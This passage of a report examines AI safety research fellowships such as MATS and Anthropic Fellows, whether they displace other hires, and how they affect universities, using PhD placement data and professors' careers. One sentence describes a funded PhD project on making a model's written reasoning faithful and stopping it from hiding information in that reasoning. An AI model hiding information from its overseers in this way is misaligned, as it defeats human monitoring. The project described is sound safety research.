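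The result is about start-ups rather than researchers, but it fits what MATS alumni reported in 2024, when 72% called mentoring the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. It also suggests that a newcomer might gain less from a stipend alone, such as a grant to work independently, than from the same money with a good mentor.

### Who would have had the job instead

A near-miss study can show that a program helped its participants get jobs, but not whether it helped the employers. If every fellow who joins a lab takes the place of an equally good applicant, the study could find a large effect on careers while the labs' safety research stayed the same.

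None of the 17 programs had published anything on this. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that came close, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. She also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research programs in 2026, so a junior job is more likely to have several good candidates.

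In his interviews for MATS, John Teichman found that, besides the shortage of supervisors, internal limits on staff numbers kept some larger organizations from expanding. Hiring one person there probably means not hiring another. But he also found that employers were so afraid of a bad hire that some might leave a job empty rather than take a chance on a stranger. A fellowship that lets them watch someone work for months could lead to a hire that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

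Even when a fellow takes a job that someone else would have filled, the employer may save time on its search, though a research fellowship may not be the cheapest way to save that time. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others found that three months was often too short to tell who could work without close supervision.

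Employers could supply better evidence fairly easily. Thomas-Walters suggested looking at how long jobs stay open and how often employers have to readvertise them. She would also ask hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person they chose hadn't applied. Anthropic could answer these questions for the fellows it hires, because it runs both the program and the recruitment.

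## What universities gained and lost

Nobody has published a study comparing applicants whom these programs narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, so the best clues to the programs' effect on universities are how the programs worked and what jobs new AI researchers were taking anyway.

### The programs compared

In this table, "unknown" means that nobody seems to have published the answer.

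| Program | Career stage | Tie to a university | Access | Freedom to publish | Hired by the host | Went or returned to a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency | New graduates to experienced engineers | None required | Google's internal tools | Residents published widely | "Many" of the first 27; share unknown | Probably at least 7 of the first 27 |
| OpenAI Scholars | Beginners, later with some experience | None required | Cloud credits | Final project had to be open source | At least 5 of 32 | None known |
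| OpenAI Fellows | People free to take a full-time job | None required | Work on OpenAI's teams | Rules unknown; first class contributed to papers | All 6 in the second class; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI Residency | Specialists from other fields | None required | Work on OpenAI's teams | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Superalignment Fellowship | Graduate students | Stayed enrolled | Money for outside computing | Results had to be public | Unknown | Enrolled during the grant; later careers unknown |
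| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Mixed | None required | API credits, no internal systems | OpenAI expects a research output | Too early | Too early |
| Google DeepMind PhD internships | Doctoral students | Stay enrolled | Depends on the project | Unknown | Unknown | Most have a degree to finish; share unknown |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mixed; at first mainly mid-career | None required | Mostly open models and public APIs | A public output is the aim | Over 35% of past fellows | Michael Hanna; share unknown |
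| MATS | Mixed; 48% were students in winter 2023–24 | None required | Depends on the mentor | Fellows publish | No host lab; share at mentors' labs unknown | 4 of 18 extension fellows in a follow-up |

Only Anthropic has given the share of participants hired across several cohorts, and no program has published the share who went to a university. The last column therefore relies on individual careers, a small follow-up and a list of the universities that Google's residents chose.

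### Why people return or stay

Participants' return to a university is most closely tied to whether they stay enrolled during the program. A doctoral intern has a supervisor and an unfinished thesis to go back to, while a former Google resident had to apply for a PhD and give up a salary. But interns can still leave for industry once they graduate, as Yihao Xue did by later taking a job at Google.

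Universities also benefit when participants are early in their careers, though less reliably. According to MATS, 17% of its winter 2023–24 fellows, not counting those still studying, had a master's as their highest degree. People at this stage can still choose a PhD, but they might skip it if a lab makes them an offer first.

Open tools, such as circuit-tracer and the code for *AugMix*, bring research back even when the people don't return.

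A long trial with a potential manager makes recruitment more likely. OpenAI's Fellows spent four months on one of its teams, and OpenAI hired everyone in the second class. The MATS extension is longer, yet among the fellows who answered the 2024 follow-up, more were at universities than at labs. One reason may be that extension fellows usually work from MATS's offices, and a mentor who likes a fellow's work may have no job to offer.

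Mid-career entrants are also more likely to stay at a lab, since most have no degree to return to. Pay matters more for students. On a yearly basis, Anthropic's stipend is more than twice the one OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship paid students who stayed in their departments.

These features tend to come together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Anthropic's program combined high pay with a trial and, at first, a focus on mid-career people. The effects would be easier to separate if a program changed one feature at a time. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter 2023–24 program, but made three other main changes at the same time.

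### Where new AI PhDs were already going

Companies were hiring most new AI PhDs in North America before Google's first residents arrived in 2016. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, which presents research by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that industry's share rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. Life sciences companies recruited only about 30% to 40% of PhD graduates in the same period.

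The newest figures for AI are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada about their students and staff.

| Year | New AI PhDs entering industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
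| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

These shares leave out people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to about 63%.

Stanford HAI argues that the recent figures cast doubt on a "brain drain" from academia. That is fair for new PhDs between 2022 and 2024, when the number entering academia rose by 66 and the number entering industry rose by 8. But industry still hired about twice as many of them as academia did. The figures also cover only first jobs after a PhD, so they exclude professors who leave for companies and students who abandon their degrees. A first academic job may be a postdoc that lasts a year or two.

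The shift toward academia may also have been temporary. The Computing Research Association, which runs the survey, tracks 63 departments and schools that reply every year. Among their PhDs in all areas of computing, the share who went into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. The share who went into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

The survey's average response rate is 73% for US institutions, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), and the departments that reply often lose track of their graduates. In 2025, departments didn't know what kind of job 578 of their 2,093 new US computing PhDs had taken. Of the others, 61.7% went into industry. The share for the whole group could be from 45% to 72%, although neither extreme is likely.

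### Whether the programs drew more people away

A hiring figure can look much worse for universities than it is if readers don't know how many graduates normally enter industry. Suppose 20 doctoral students intern at a lab and 14 later enter industry. At the 2024 rate, 13 of any 20 new AI PhDs would have done the same, so the internship accounts for at most about one extra person, who may have preferred industry from the start.

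There is therefore little sign that the programs sent many more PhD graduates into industry. Many of these graduates may be choosing between companies rather than between industry and academia. If one joins a lab's safety team instead of an advertising company, safety research gains a researcher without universities losing anyone extra. However, the AI figures end in 2024, before Anthropic took its first fellows, so they can't show the effect of the largest lab program devoted to safety.

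The programs probably have more influence on people who don't yet have a PhD. By an estimate Laura Thomas-Walters cites, the number of people finishing safety research programs in 2026 would be more than four times the roughly 460 new AI PhDs the AI Index counted for 2024. Even allowing for graduates from other countries and from departments that didn't reply, most people in safety programs can't be new AI PhDs. Many are students or engineers, and PhD statistics don't capture the loss to universities when one of them takes a lab job instead of starting a doctorate.

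Computing departments in general aren't short of applicants. The Computing Research Association reports that international doctoral applications to 63 departments and schools rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419. Some of this growth may come from people applying to more departments. But the number of new computer science PhD students fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025. The limit seems to be the number of funded places, or students' ability to take them up, rather than interest in doing a PhD.

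When an applicant chooses a lab, the department can usually fill the place with someone else, but that person may not want to work on safety. A university could therefore lose a future safety researcher even if its student numbers stay the same.

### Professors who passed through a lab

Another way to look for returns is to check whether professors who work on safety came through a lab. Two public lists make the choice of professors transparent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* lists faculty members who want AI to remain safe, and 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists 58 researchers a prospective student might approach. Nineteen people are on both.

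Two of the 19, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt, are known to have spent time at labs. The other 17 count as unknown because nobody has traced their early careers for this comparison.

| Professor | University group | Time at a lab | Resident, intern or fellow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Cambridge, then Montreal | DeepMind, 2018 | Intern |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | OpenAI, after his PhD | None of these; postdoc or research scientist |
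| The other 17 | Various | Unknown | Unknown |

Jacob Steinhardt returned to academia after working at OpenAI, but he did not go through any of the programs in the first table. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, describes his time at OpenAI as a postdoc in its biography *Jacob Steinhardt*, while SCAI's page of the same title calls him a former research scientist there.

On Imbue's podcast (*Podcast Episode 12 Jacob Steinhardt*, 2021), Jacob Steinhardt discussed his move into robustness research as a student, his gap year at OpenAI and the funder Open Philanthropy, and what he learned at OpenAI about scaling, or how models change as they get bigger. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so, like Krueger, he was interested in safety before he went to a lab. OpenAI seems to have given him experience with large models, which he could take back to a university and pass on to students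 such as Dan Hendrycks.

The result depends on how the set is chosen. 80,000 Hours lists Colin Raffel, the former Google resident, at the University of Toronto, but the Future of Life Institute's list does not include him. A set drawn only from the 80,000 Hours list would include a resident as well as an intern.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often people return to universities from labs. Tracing all 19 wouldn't solve the problem, because the lists contain only people who became professors, or something close to it, and leave out everyone who went through a lab and stayed there. The lists are also out of date in places. The Future of Life Institute, for example, still lists Krueger at Cambridge.

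### Fewer supervisors and fewer independent checks

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's research supports the view that universities are losing something important. Brookings reports that companies' hiring of AI faculty from US computer science departments had grown eightfold since 2006, much faster than the number of computer science faculty. It also notes that much deep learning know-how isn't written down. A department that loses an experienced researcher can't replace that knowledge by reading papers.

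The loss of a junior researcher may have its largest effect years later. The median computing program awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, according to the Computing Research Association. At that rate, a professor trains about nine PhDs over 20 years. If a young researcher who would have become a professor joins a lab instead, those nine students need another supervisor, and in a small field like safety some may not find one.

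The funder that paid for computing at Krueger's Cambridge group made a similar argument. It described the group as one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe and later credited its grant with supporting several influential papers. A funder has reason to praise its own grants, but the claim that a professor can start a group where none existed is plausible.

Researchers at labs also train people. Neel Nanda had ten MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, more than many professors take on in a decade. Their ten weeks added up to about two years of research time, less than half of a typical PhD. MATS can introduce many people to the field quickly, but it doesn't give them as much time as a doctorate to develop and test ideas of their own.

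Brookings also warns that academics can't check companies' systems properly if they lack access to them or the resources to build comparable ones. Its example is a 2018 study of gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition, by Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then a Microsoft employee. As Gebru did, people with company jobs can do this kind of research, but academics can criticize a company's products without needing an employer's permission.

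Safety research provides evidence for this concern too. Academics broke the defense that Google's residents had helped develop, and found limits to the subliminal learning results. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the defense, later went to work for labs, so universities lost a skilled critic.

The Brookings article recommends public computing resources and better support for academics whom companies might hire away, but the public spending it describes is small next to that of companies. A planned US research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, while Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. Money for individual posts may go further. The article praises Canada's research chairs, which fund competitive salaries and grants. Krueger holds a similar post, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, though it is unclear whether the chair persuaded him to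 move from Cambridge.

### What labs can teach

The case for labs is that many of these people would not have found a suitable supervisor at a university. MATS had about 100 mentors in summer 2026, compared with 58 supervisors on 80,000 Hours' list. That list is incomplete, and some people, such as Krueger and Steinhardt, are in both groups. But a student whose department has nobody working on safety may learn more from a few months with a lab researcher than from years with a professor in another field.

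Labs can also offer experience that few departments can. A student in Krueger's poorly equipped group at Cambridge, for example, couldn't have learned to run experiments on hundreds of GPUs. People at labs and safety organizations told John Teichman, who interviewed them for MATS, that they wanted candidates who could navigate a large codebase and work on it with many others. They suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and code, since even the existing programs don't teach these skills well enough.

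Teichman's interviews are good evidence of what employers think they need, but weaker evidence that only labs can provide it. MATS reports that when labs hire people to build safety measures into their products, they mostly choose from their own engineers, because the work requires years of industry experience. Outside fellows are more likely to enter safety research, much of which they can do with open models. Universities could teach more of that research if they had the supervisors and computing power, so the argument for training researchers at labs is partly an argument for funding universities better.

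Labs are short of supervisors too, so they and universities are competing for the same few people.

### Junior and senior researchers in 2026

The employers Teichman interviewed mainly wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organizations expected that within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments, they would place more value on "Connectors", who create new lines of research. They also wanted more people to manage projects and help other researchers.

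AI may raise the standard for beginners. Some lab teams reported that their work had changed completely in three years and that AI agents now built entire features. Senior engineers used these tools better because they could recognize badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone then had to rewrite. Organizations expected that over the next two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgment about what to study.

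This could help universities, because a PhD is supposed to teach someone to choose a problem and work on it for years. That is closer to what a Connector does than a four-month project from a mentor's list. But someone who starts a PhD in 2026 may not finish until after the period these employers were describing, and a lab may still hire people it thinks are promising sooner.

The forecasts come from people who are hiring now, and employers can easily be wrong about future jobs. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, MATS had not formally checked, though it thought the broad types of role still made sense. Demand for supervisors and teachers might have looked even greater if universities had been a separate category.

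Despite these expectations, Anthropic and MATS have continued to expand their programs. More places for juniors could worsen the shortage of supervisors in the short run, because every new fellow needs a mentor. The longer-run effect depends on how many fellows become mentors.

### Nonprofits and governments

Many people who leave universities for safety research don't go to labs. Most of the fellows in Christopher Clay's dataset were at nonprofits, and MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. These organizations can do some of the independent checking that Brookings wants from academics. They can also train people, though they don't award PhDs and may depend on a few donors.

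Some researchers work at both a university and a nonprofit. According to MATS, Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley and heads Transluce, a nonprofit he founded to build open tools for understanding advanced AI systems. Krueger also has a nonprofit, Evitable. Both returned to academia after working at a lab, but their nonprofits now take time they could spend with their students. A count that assigned each person to only one destination would miss this.

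Nonprofits also pay for research at universities. The Future of Life Institute funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and offers professors money for students who work on existential safety. The University of Cambridge advertised a *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, funded by Coefficient Giving. The student would begin by working on how to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it actually reaches its answers, and how to prevent it from hiding information in that reasoning. The funder influences the topic, as a lab's mentors do in a fellowship, but the student earns a doctorate and works in a university group from the start.

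Governments can support academics in a similar way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60 projects, in fields that included mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Researchers in these fields may have no reason to move to a lab. Judging by the number of applications, many more would probably work on alignment if someone paid for it.
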